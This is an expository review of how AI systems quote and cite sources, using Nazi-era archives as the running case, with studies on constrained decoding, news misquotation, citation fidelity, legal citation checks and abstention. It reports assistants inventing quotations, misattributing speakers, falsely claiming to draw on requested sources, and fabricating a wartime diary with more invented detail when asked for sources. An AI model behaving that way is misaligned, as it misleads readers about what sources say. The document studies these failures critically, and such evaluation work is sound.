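Signé and colleagues' method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding, lets the model write the quotation but controls each token. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. The software then allows only tokens that continue a sequence in the retrieved text, or a closing bracket, which returns the model to free writing.

As a short worked example, suppose that the search has retrieved only the poster line "The truth is always stronger than the lie", that each word is one token, and that capitals do not matter.

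| Quotation so far | Words allowed next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | the, truth, is, always, stronger, than, lie |
| The | truth, lie |
| The truth | is |
| The truth is | always |
| The truth is always | stronger |
| The truth is always stronger | than |
| The truth is always stronger than | the |
| The truth is always stronger than the | lie |
| The truth is always stronger than the lie | None |

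The closing bracket is allowed at every step, and in the last row it is the only choice. The word "the" occurs twice in the line, so after "the" alone the model can continue with "truth" or "lie". After "stronger than the", the only word that can follow is "lie". Real tokens are often parts of words, and they differ between capital and lowercase letters, so the actual lists would look different, but the same rule applies. The software builds an index of every point where the model could start copying, so that it can find the permitted tokens quickly.

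The blocking takes place just before the software picks a token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software changes the scores as follows:

new score = old score, if the token continues the source text or closes the quotation

new score = −∞, for every other token

When the software converts the scores into probabilities, every blocked token gets a probability of 0, and the remaining ones are scaled up to add to 1. Suppose that after "The truth is" the model gives "never" a probability of 0.60, "always" 0.08 and the closing bracket 0.02. The software blocks "never" because it is not in the source, and blocks every other token except "always" and the closing bracket. "Always" then has a probability of 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8, and the closing bracket 0.2.

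The quotation would therefore end after "The truth is" one time in five. The model would no longer have to copy the source and could continue in its own words with "never stronger than the lie". The quoted part would be exact, but the full sentence would have Goebbels deny what he claimed.

Signé and colleagues tested the method on about 7,700 questions. These came from a medical exam, a second medical set with longer source texts and answers, a general set whose questions often require several sources, and a new set on aviation and space. They mainly compared the method with using only a prompt to tell the same models to quote in brackets. The table gives averages over the four sets.

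| Model | Exact quotations, prompted | Exact quotations, constrained | Matches the reference answer, prompted | Matches the reference answer, constrained | Seconds per answer, prompted | Seconds per answer, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 20.1% | 21.4% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1% | 100.0% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 1.3 | 2.9 |

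The constraint made nearly every quotation exact. The rare failures seem to have occurred when the model produced the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token. The software did not recognise that token, so the model wrote the "quotation" without the constraint. A string match on the finished answer would catch these cases, so it works well alongside the constraint.

Requiring exact copying improved the wording of the quotations far more than the choice of what to quote. The excerpts matched the reference answer in only about a fifth to a third of cases, and the prompted models scored about the same. The scores are low partly because the references in the second medical set are whole free-form answers, which no excerpt was likely to match.

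The answers read about as well as before, judging by their overlap with the reference answers. The larger drawback was that constrained answers took longer, at 6.0 to 6.6 seconds on the longer medical texts, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for prompted ones. The delay would hardly matter to a historian looking for a quotation.

When Signé and colleagues added four unrelated passages to each aviation question, the constraint lowered the share of Mistral-Nemo's excerpts that matched the reference from 29.9% to 26.0%. It made little difference for the other two models. In the other three sets, the models received only the correct text, so those results provide little evidence about what happens after a poor search.

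About a quarter of the aviation questions had no answer in the text, and the models were supposed to reply "No answer". With only the original passage in the prompt, the constrained versions were between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate at telling answerable from unanswerable questions. This small loss suggests that a system can combine forced copying with abstention.

Exact copying alone does not ensure a correct answer. NEST is an older method that copies from the source mainly to save time. Between 91% and 99% of the pieces it copied were exact, but only 4% to 10% matched the reference answer. In one example, NEST copied a single digit from the source and gave the number of aircraft as 11 instead of 117.

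In 2022, Menick and colleagues presented GopherCite, which could block tokens that did not occur in its sources while it was writing a quotation, and write freely elsewhere. Signé and colleagues later used a very similar method, although they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously enforced exact quotation in this way within a system that mixes quotation and free writing. The later work is valuable mainly for its measurements.

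The older version was also less strict. According to Menick and colleagues, the model could begin a new quotation inside one that was already open, which might join words from different parts of a page. They called it a prototype and kept the penalty for inexact quotations during training. Blocking alone gave poor evidence when used with Gopher before any special training. Raters found 20.7% of those answers to ELI5 questions plausible and supported, compared with 42.1% when a program chose the sentences most similar to the model's answer.

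To block tokens, the operator also needs control over the model's token scores. This is straightforward if the operator runs an open model on its own computers. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may not allow this control, in which case the operator has to rely on a string match or on copying selected text.

### Citation features from model providers

Some companies that sell access to language models offer a citation feature that returns text from a document the customer supplies. If the model gives only a position, such as characters 1,200 to 1,290, and the provider's software copies the text from there, the excerpt must match the stored document. If the model writes out the excerpt itself, the customer still needs to check it against the document with a string match.

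In both cases the customer should check whether the promise covers only the returned excerpt. The model may repeat part of the excerpt in its answer with a word changed, and a reader who sees a citation beside it will assume the wording is right. The excerpt is also only as accurate as the text the provider stores. If the provider runs OCR on a scanned page that the customer uploads, an exact excerpt will reproduce the OCR errors.

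A customer can test the feature with an altered document. For example, they can change the poster line to "The truth is usually stronger than the lie", upload it, and ask for the sentence. If the feature returns "always", the word must have come from the model. Famous lines are best for this test because the model is most likely to have memorised them. A few correct results would be encouraging, but only the provider's documentation can establish that a program does the copying every time.

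### Exact excerpts that reverse the meaning

All of these methods compare an excerpt with the stored text, and none of them compares it with what the speaker meant. Suppose that an archive contains this invented passage from a minister's wartime broadcast:

"Our enemies tell their soldiers that we shoot prisoners. We do not shoot prisoners. Deserters from our own army will be shot."

A system could quote it in any of these ways:

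| Excerpt | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "we shoot prisoners" | The enemies, who are supposed to have made the claim |
| "We … shoot prisoners" | The words "do not" |
| "prisoners … will be shot" | The end of one sentence and the subject of the next |

Each excerpt makes the minister appear to admit to a war crime that he was denying. The first is continuous, so it passes a strict string match, and constrained copying would also allow every word of it. The other two would pass a string match that permits ellipses, and a model with constrained copying could build them from two separate quotations. A historian might have good evidence that the minister was lying, but the broadcast is still evidence of a denial, and a system that quotes it as a confession is citing a confession that does not exist.

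The program can prevent this by showing the surrounding text. It can extend each excerpt to whole sentences, add at least the sentence before and the sentence after, and highlight the words that the answer quotes. In this case, a reader would see the denial immediately. The surrounding text also makes an ellipsis much less dangerous, because the reader can see the missing words.

A quotation can mislead even when it is a whole sentence. If the minister had said "Our enemies spread the following story. We shoot prisoners", a system could copy the second sentence in full and still misrepresent him. A passage in Murphy's translation of *Mein Kampf* has the same problem, because "All this" refers to an accusation in the sentences before it. A whole paragraph is therefore a safer default than a single sentence.

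The program should also take the speaker's name and the date from the archive's record and display them with the paragraph. In a trial transcript, it needs to go back to the last change of speaker, which may be a page earlier. If the speaker is reading from a document, it also has to go back to where he names it. Otherwise the reader could mistake Streicher's quotation from *The Times* for his own opinion.

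A paragraph will not show everything that matters, since a speaker may contradict himself ten pages later or in another speech. Menick and colleagues suggest addressing such selective quotation with a second AI system that looks for evidence against the answer, though they did not build one. A simple version could search the same document again for passages that oppose the quoted claim and show the best of them beside it, following the same rules for exact copying.

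## Assistants with web search: how often quotations and citations fail

Many people who want a Goebbels quotation will ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini rather than a system that searches one archive. The assistant searches the open web, reads a few pages and writes an answer with links. Users usually can't tell whether the model wrote out the quotation itself or a program copied it, which would prevent altered wording. The nearest evidence of how often such quotations are wrong comes from news and law, because people in those fields can open the cited page and compare the words.

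### Misquoted news

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity. It asked them to use BBC News where possible and unblocked its website for the test. BBC journalists who knew the subjects found significant problems in 51% of the answers (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*).

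The journalists also found eight quotations that differed from the cited BBC article or did not appear in it. ChatGPT was the only assistant with none. The BBC divided these eight quotations by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations to get an error rate of 13%. This is not quite the share of quotations or of answers that were wrong, because it divides one by the other. Eight cases are also too few to rank the assistants. In an example from the BBC's news report, Perplexity misquoted a story about the Middle East, using "restraint" for Iran's first response and "aggressive" for Israel's actions, which made the BBC appear to take sides.

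The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a much larger test, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025). Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster began its questions with a request to use its own sources, such as "Use DW sources where possible". Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

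They rated direct quotations separately, checking whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problems, all answers | Significant quotation problems, answers with quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 20% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | About 11%, together with Perplexity |
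| Perplexity | 15% | About 11%, together with ChatGPT |
| Copilot | 15% | 4% |
| All four | 31% | 12% |

The 11% figure comes from subtracting Gemini's and Copilot's cases from the total. Copilot's low rate may partly reflect caution, since Copilot also quoted least often.

The 12% is a share of answers, so an answer with three bad quotations counts once. If every answer had contained three quotations and each had gone wrong independently, an error rate of about 4% per quotation would have produced the same result. But errors seem to cluster. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave three quotations, all altered or apparently invented.

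The 12% also leaves out small changes. In the toolkit that accompanies the study, the EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. A strict string match would therefore have rejected more quotations than the journalists did.

One of the Birmingham quotations was a rewritten version of a real statement by Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union.

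| Graham, in the BBC article | Graham, according to Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

Perplexity also dropped her first five words, "The bottom line is that". Excluding those, its version differs from hers by nine word edits over 16 words, a drift of 0.56. The two English translations of Hitler's sentence about the big lie differ by almost the same amount, but translation can't explain the drift here because the source and the answer were both in English. Perplexity's wording mostly keeps her meaning but loses the anger of "savage".

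Other changes affected the meaning. A European Parliament statement on Turkey insisted that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's version ended by saying the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a principle into a finding about Turkey. It also did not attribute the statement to the Parliament. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the minister correctly. Gemini quoted a description of Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" that was not in its source.

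Canada's French-language broadcaster traced one false quotation to its probable source. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT had probably presented the reporters' summary as Trudeau's own words, much as quotation sites attribute Trevor-Roper's summary to Goebbels.

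### False claims about where an answer came from

Sourcing problems were more common than bad quotations. The journalists counted links to pages that did not support the claim, answers without a source, and unverifiable statements about sources.

Gemini accounted for much of the total. Of its answers, 42% had no link to a specific page, and 54% contained an incorrect or unverifiable statement about their sources. The second figure was no more than 4% for any other assistant. In one answer to NPR, an American public radio network, Gemini wrote that it was "drawing from NPR sources" but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR.

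The EBU and BBC suspect that the instruction to use a particular broadcaster prompted this, and that Gemini complied only in how it worded its answer. A user who asks for a quotation from the German Propaganda Archive gives the same kind of instruction. The archive's name in the answer is therefore weak evidence that the quotation came from there, unless the answer links to a page that contains the quoted words.

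Assistants also wrongly reported that a broadcaster had not covered a subject. ChatGPT made this error about the German broadcaster ZDF's coverage of the World Cup, and Perplexity made it about the Portuguese broadcaster RTP's coverage of why people hate Tesla.

Perplexity made a more serious mistake when it found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The absence of a record from a website or archive does not show that an event never happened. The German Propaganda Archive, for example, does not have most of the speeches Hitler gave.

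### What changed between the tests

The BBC compared 362 of its answers from the first test with 237 from the second. The share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The share of Gemini's BBC answers with sourcing problems stayed at about 47%, while the shares for the other three assistants fell to between 10% and 15%.

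The BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first test and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress. The comparison also gives little information about quotations, because the earlier 13% and the later 12% come from different calculations and different sets of broadcasters.

A Polish group repeated the research and presented its results in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, an article on how AI distorts the news, reports that the results were close to those of the earlier studies. In July 2026 the EBU was still using its 2025 figures to call for rules on AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 2025 figures come from assistants running on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer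 models may misquote less often, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a user would get today.

### Real pages that do not support the sentence

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested citations on a much larger scale. They asked each of ten models with web search the same 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, websites where people ask specialists about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They then downloaded the pages the models cited, which gave them 761,495 pairs of a sentence and its cited page.

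GPT-4o-mini then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it represented the page, with a score of 1 or 2 counting as a failure. Many earlier tests recorded only whether the source supported the claim. The five-level scale also distinguishes partial failures, such as omitting an important qualifier, reversing what the source says, or relying on a loosely related passage. Three people rated a sample of 200 pairs, and the model's scores agreed well with theirs.

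Overall, 30.6% of the citations failed. The rates for six of the ten models show how widely they varied.

| Model | Citations that failed on fidelity |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13.1% |
| Perplexity, with reasoning | 18.0% |
| Perplexity, without reasoning | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% |

Perplexity's failure rate was much lower with reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For xAI's models, the rate differed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so reasoning doesn't reliably reduce failures.

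Partial failures were rare. Most sentences had either full support on the page or none, which Seo and colleagues interpret as a model either using the source or ignoring it. Some sentences that seem invented could be faithful to the source, because software that downloads pages often misses text that is behind a paywall or loads late. Human raters working from the same download would make the same mistake.

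Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because many of the pages they could not download were forums, where problems are probably more common. This is a good argument about the choice of sources but a less convincing one about fidelity, since a model can summarise a forum post accurately.

The models that represented their sources most faithfully were often not the best at choosing them. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to a kind of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku. Even in a search limited to a good archive, a model could still cite a good page for a claim the page doesn't make.

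Even a low failure rate affects many answers, because one answer can contain a lot of citations. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 per answer. If its failures had been spread at random over answers of that length, the share of answers with at least one would have been

1 − (1 − 0.131)¹²·⁷ ≈ 0.83

The actual share was 62.9%, probably because failures cluster and some answers have few citations. A reader who checks one link and finds that it supports the sentence still knows little about the other eleven or so.

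A correct answer can have bad citations. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and had no fidelity failures. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed.

### Asking a model to check the quotation

A designer might respond by having a second model check each citation. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on this task, using American court opinions and legal briefs. One real filing shows why such checks are needed. It quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* as holding that "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The reference was correct, but the opinion does not contain those words.

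Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, and had to determine whether the page supported the claim. Verma deliberately made some citations wrong. In the easy tests, he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and the models detected at least 93% of these errors. In the hard tests, he kept the case but changed the page number, so the model received a different page of the same judgment. The models detected only 37% to 61% of these errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

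| Model, on court opinions | Wrong pages it caught | Correct citations it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The later OpenAI models rejected far fewer correct citations than GPT-4o, but they did not catch more of the wrong pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro also caught no more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fewest correct citations and also caught the fewest wrong pages.

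False alarms would still be a nuisance. Suppose an archive had 1,000 citations to check and 50 had the wrong page. At GPT-5's rates, the model would catch about 28 of the 50 and reject about 110 correct ones, so about four out of five warnings would be false.

In one hard case, a court had quoted from a judgment that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly explained that the page "explicitly says" something similar. About two thirds of the explanations for such mistakes contained a claim of this kind. A user who read the explanation instead of the page would become more confident in a bad citation.

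Most of the hard cases included words in quotation marks. Among the altered citations with a quotation that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Verma calculated this percentage only from those mistakes, so it does not measure what share of legal quotations are false or what share of false ones GPT-5 misses.

Suppose GPT-5 checks 100 altered citations with quotations and misses 45, roughly its rate for all the hard cases in court opinions. In about 41 of those 45, the quoted words would not appear on the page, so a string match against the page would flag them. Together, GPT-5 and the string match would catch about 96 of the 100. The string match would also flag some correct quotations unless it allowed for brackets and ellipses.

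The program must compare the quotation with the cited page before it searches the whole document. Verma changed only the page number, so the words are normally still somewhere in the same judgment, and a search of the whole judgment would report a match even though the cited page is wrong. If the program finds the words only on another page, it can suggest the correct page number. This would help with the Nuremberg records, which have two sets of page numbers.

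Verma also told the models to check whether the quoted words were on the page. With this instruction, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of the correct citations, up from 11.6%. Where the citation included a quotation, the instruction raised the share of wrong pages it caught by 14.1 percentage points. In the example above, a string match raised that share by about 41 points, so asking a model to compare the words is a poor substitute for using a program.

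Verma's hard cases are artificial, and some of the altered pages may support the claim by chance. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time. The models may therefore have missed somewhat fewer real errors than the table suggests.

### What search adds

The news and Stack Exchange studies can't show how much search helped, because every assistant had it. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without search on the same questions, as *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did with a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model wrote long reports on 72 questions of Chinese law.

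They scored each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim. The report's trust score is the average over its citations of

existence × fidelity × applicability

Because the three scores are multiplied, a zero on any of them gives the citation a total of zero. This suits legal sources because a judgment often sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it. A report could describe that argument accurately but cite it as if the court had agreed. The judgment exists and the description is accurate, but the citation does not support the claim.

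Li and colleagues also measured how much legal evidence each report supplied, whether or not it used that evidence correctly. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Search available to the model | Amount of evidence | Existence | Fidelity | Applicability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Laws | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Laws and cases | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
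| Laws, cases and the web | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

Searching the laws helped a little, mainly because more of the cited sources existed. Adding case search gave the reports much more evidence but lowered their trust score. The 72 reports contained only four citations of cases without search and 146 with case search, and a case is usually harder to describe and apply than a numbered article of a law. The lower score therefore doesn't show that search made the model worse at citing the same material. Differences of a few hundredths over 72 reports may also be partly chance.

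The trust score gives a perfect 1 to a report without citations. Farui, a commercial legal system, had the highest trust score of the seven systems in the main comparison, 0.91, but scored only 0.03 for evidence. A quotation system could also get a perfect score by never quoting anything, so a test of quotations also has to count how often the system fails to quote a document that the archive holds.

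The scripture test by Mubarak and colleagues is a closer comparison for exact wording. One model in that test quoted verses much more accurately with retrieval. But a search can find scripture by chapter and verse numbers, which most speeches don't have.

Search may also make assistants less likely to decline to answer. The EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that assistants declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, as they adopted web search. The models changed in other ways during that year, so search may not be the only cause. In the EBU's test, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes questions added by individual broadcasters.

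### From the news to a speech from the 1930s

Some of these problems should be less serious for a speech from 1933, because its text no longer changes, even if its translations do. Leaving sourcing aside, the assistants in the EBU study did worst on changing stories. For example, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

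Assistants that confuse one kind of source with another when quoting news would probably do the same with propaganda archives. When Radio France asked whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme as if it were serious reporting, and added words to the quotation. The Nazi press also printed jokes, caricature captions and invented dialogue, which an assistant could mistake for plain statements.

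The news figures may not fully reflect the problems that translation adds. If a user asks in English for a sentence that the assistant finds only in German, the assistant may put its own translation in quotation marks, although no published translation has those words. It should show the German next to the English and label the English as its own translation.

The effect of memorised text is harder to predict. News from May 2025 was too recent to be in the training data of many models the EBU tested, while famous lines from the 1930s appear there many times. A memorised version could help a model copy a damaged passage, or the model could quote it instead of the wording on the page.

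A fairly small experiment could measure these effects. A researcher could choose 100 little-known sentences from the German Propaganda Archive, describe each one without quoting it, and ask an assistant for the exact words without search, with web search, and with the archive page pasted into the question. The researcher could then count the correct quotations by string match against the page. Comparing the first two results would show how much search helps, and comparing the last two would show how much accuracy the assistant loses by failing to find or use the page. The researcher should also include some forged quotations among the requests, to see whether the assistant recognises them.

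An error rate of 12% measured on 100 questions would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 30% but not from 15%.

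## When the archive is missing: a wartime diary that is not online

A system can check a quotation only against text it can access, and a lot of historical writing has never been online. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Jordan Sand (2026), a professor of Japanese history at Georgetown University, describes what three chatbots did with one such text.

For the past few years Sand has given his students a paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old Japanese schoolgirl, whom he calls Setsuko S. She was living in the countryside as an evacuee, going to school and working in an aircraft factory. The entry, dated 20 August 1944, is about Saipan, a Pacific island that American forces had captured more than a month earlier. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and Sand translated the paragraph himself.

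In spring 2026 a puzzling misquotation in a student's paper made him wonder whether a language model had obtained his translation. He asked Google's Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, what Setsuko S. wrote about Saipan in her diary.

Gemini answered that she was a typist for a company on the island. It summarised her supposed diary over several paragraphs and gave its opening words as "Now begins our cave life". Sand traced the phrase to an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary, which popular accounts of the battle often quote. ChatGPT made up several lines and presented them as direct quotations. When Sand asked the two chatbots for sources, they added more detail to their inventions. DeepSeek correctly replied that there were no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for the diary.

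One question about one diary can't show which chatbot is more reliable, and Sand hesitates to generalise from it. He doesn't report whether any of the chatbots searched the web. Nobody can now repeat the test under the same conditions, because his article quotes two sentences from the diary and a chatbot with web search could find them there.

### Why the invented diary sounded familiar

Sand's question did not mention the battle or place Setsuko on the island. But most English texts that connect Japan with Saipan are about the battle, so a model that predicts likely words will tend to put a Japanese diarist in the middle of it. A model that misquotes *The Great Gatsby* has at least some trace of the real sentence from training, whereas the model Sand asked probably had no trace of Setsuko's diary and drew entirely on the best-known accounts of Saipan. Sand calls this the "lowest common denominator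 problem".

The invented diary also got Setsuko's outlook wrong. Gemini described a woman who watched the American ships arrive and moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment". The real Setsuko had read a Japanese newspaper's version of an American report on civilian suicides, and she hoped to be as strong as the women who had died. Sand teaches the paragraph because it shows how the wartime press shaped a teenager's thinking. Gemini replaced this evidence that propaganda worked with an account of someone who stopped believing it.

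Sand also argues that companies design chatbots to put pleasing users ahead of informing them. He points out that Gemini called the diary "one of the most powerful civilian testimonies" and ChatGPT called it "one of the most frequently cited". His test is weak evidence about the companies' motives, since people often write this way about war diaries and a model could be imitating them. DeepSeek's answer also counts against his suggestion that invention is fundamental to how chatbots work.

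### Why a source may be missing

A search that finds nothing can have several causes, and the system can tell only some of them apart.

| Why the text is missing | Example | What the system can know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has digitised it | Setsuko's diary | That it exists, if a catalogue or article mentions it |
| The archive has page images but no full text | Many of Harvard's Nuremberg papers | The document's description, but not whether it contains a phrase |
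| The site blocks crawlers or charges for access | Subscription databases | That the site refused access, and sometimes the title |
| The owner has withdrawn it, or the site has closed | The Holocaust History Project | That the old address fails, and whether a copy exists elsewhere |
| It is online, but the search missed it | Some of the French documents in the TRACE test | Only which searches it ran |

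The University of Illinois Library warns that AI systems are not allowed to use many sources. TPS Collective's *Teaching the Limitations of AI in Primary Source Research* names several collections that ChatGPT can't reach, including ProQuest's History Vault and Gale's archive on slavery. A student whose university subscribes to one of them could open it quickly, so an AI system should name any relevant database it can identify.

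If nobody has digitised a text and no web page mentions it, the search results look the same as if the search had missed an online copy, so the system can report only what it searched.

### How one archive closed and another plans to survive

The Holocaust History Project, which typed up volumes of the first Nuremberg trial, had its own website for about seventeen years. Writers Write's *The Holocaust History Project* (1998) announced its opening in March 1998. Karmasyn (2016), the director of PHDN, writes in *Why is the Holocaust History Project hosted by PHDN.ORG?* that the team moved on and that Harry Mazal, the main force behind the project, died in 2011. After that the site was often offline, and it stopped working altogether sometime in 2015. Too few people seem to have been left to keep it running, though Karmasyn doesn't give an exact date or the immediate cause.

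The site went offline and came back repeatedly for several years, so a single failed request would not have shown that it had closed. A system should retry later before reporting that a source is gone.

PHDN saved part of the site and put it back online. Karmasyn warns that some pages may be missing or broken, and that repairs are slow. PHDN's *Archives & Searches* says that it restores the content of such sites without altering it and takes no responsibility for their mistakes. This is the right policy for a copy, but typing errors such as "21 Nov. 95" will probably remain. The copied pages still invite readers to report typos to the original team, though PHDN says in a note on The Holocaust History Project's *Donations* page that it doesn't know whether the organisation still exists.

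Old links are also a problem. Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Harry Mazal on the Holocaust History Project* still directs readers to the original address. If a system follows that link and gets an error, it should look for a copy. A citation to the copy should name both sites and give the date shown on the page, because the text may be from 1999 even though PHDN put it online much later.

Bytwerk, who is retired, expects to keep working on the German Propaganda Archive, though with less energy than before. He reports that Calvin University has agreed to keep the site available after he dies or if he can no longer run it. His large collection of original material will go to Michigan State University's Special Collections. A reader in 2050 might therefore find the English translation on Calvin's website but would have to ask Michigan State for the German.

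The university's promise may not cover the whole archive. Bytwerk (2006) explained that he had put some of it on his own server because he wanted to show his students how internet advertising worked, and Calvin did not allow advertisements on its server. His page on forgeries, *False Nazi Quotations*, is on his own server, and he doesn't say whether the promise covers it. If it doesn't, the genuine Goebbels articles could stay online while the page that exposes the false quotation disappears.

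The original reason for the separation seems to no longer apply, because the archive's FAQ now says that advertisements help cover the university's support. Moving the page on forgeries to Calvin's server might therefore be fairly easy. A library that wants to preserve a copy of the site needs Bytwerk's permission and should ask for it while he can still give it.

### Do models admit that the passages lack the answer?

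When a source is missing, a search usually returns passages on a related subject. A search for Setsuko's diary might return passages from the soldier's diary. The system then has to detect that none of these passages contains what the user asked for.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave this condition a definition. The retrieved text *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if

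there is an answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q*, given the information in *C*

The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because he might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. A model can judge whether a text is sufficient without knowing the right answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

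The test only requires a plausible answer, so false text can count as sufficient. A quotation site that attributes the forged "big lie" passage to Goebbels would pass. The test is useful when a source is missing, but identifying a forged quotation requires checking where the words came from.

Joren and colleagues then compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52% when it had passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. These drops are partly good, because many of the passages contained the answer. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The gap is very large, though the two percentages probably cover different sets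 of questions, since the passages were insufficient for only some of them.

A newer experiment, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), suggests the opposite. It tested 27 models on questions about *Minecraft*, a video game whose makers keep adding new objects. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. 700 questions had answers in that version, and another 300 were about things the wiki documented only later. Some models ran both with and without reasoning, which made 40 configurations.

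Without retrieval, the models correctly responded that they lacked the information for 17.1% of the unanswerable questions, wrongly denied that the object existed for 32.4%, and, by subtraction, gave an unsupported answer to about half. After one search, these figures were 56.4%, 13.8% and about 30%.

So irrelevant passages do not always make wrong answers more likely than no passages do. The results probably differ because the models behaved differently without passages. In the earlier tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no passages, so adding them could only make it abstain less. In the *Minecraft* test, most models guessed or denied the premise without passages. A retrieved list of leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour could then help them identify that copper was missing. The two experiments also used different instructions and questions, so their results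 cannot show how much each factor mattered.

Repeated searching reduced the benefit. When models had the option of up to two more rounds of searching, proper abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. An assistant that kept searching for Setsuko's diary could similarly answer from the soldier's diary.

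The models differed enormously, as these five configurations show.

| Model | Abstained, no passages | Abstained, one search | Abstained, repeated searches | Tried the answerable questions, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
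| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 99.9% |

Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to abstention. A designer can't assume that the newest model will be better at abstaining when information is missing.

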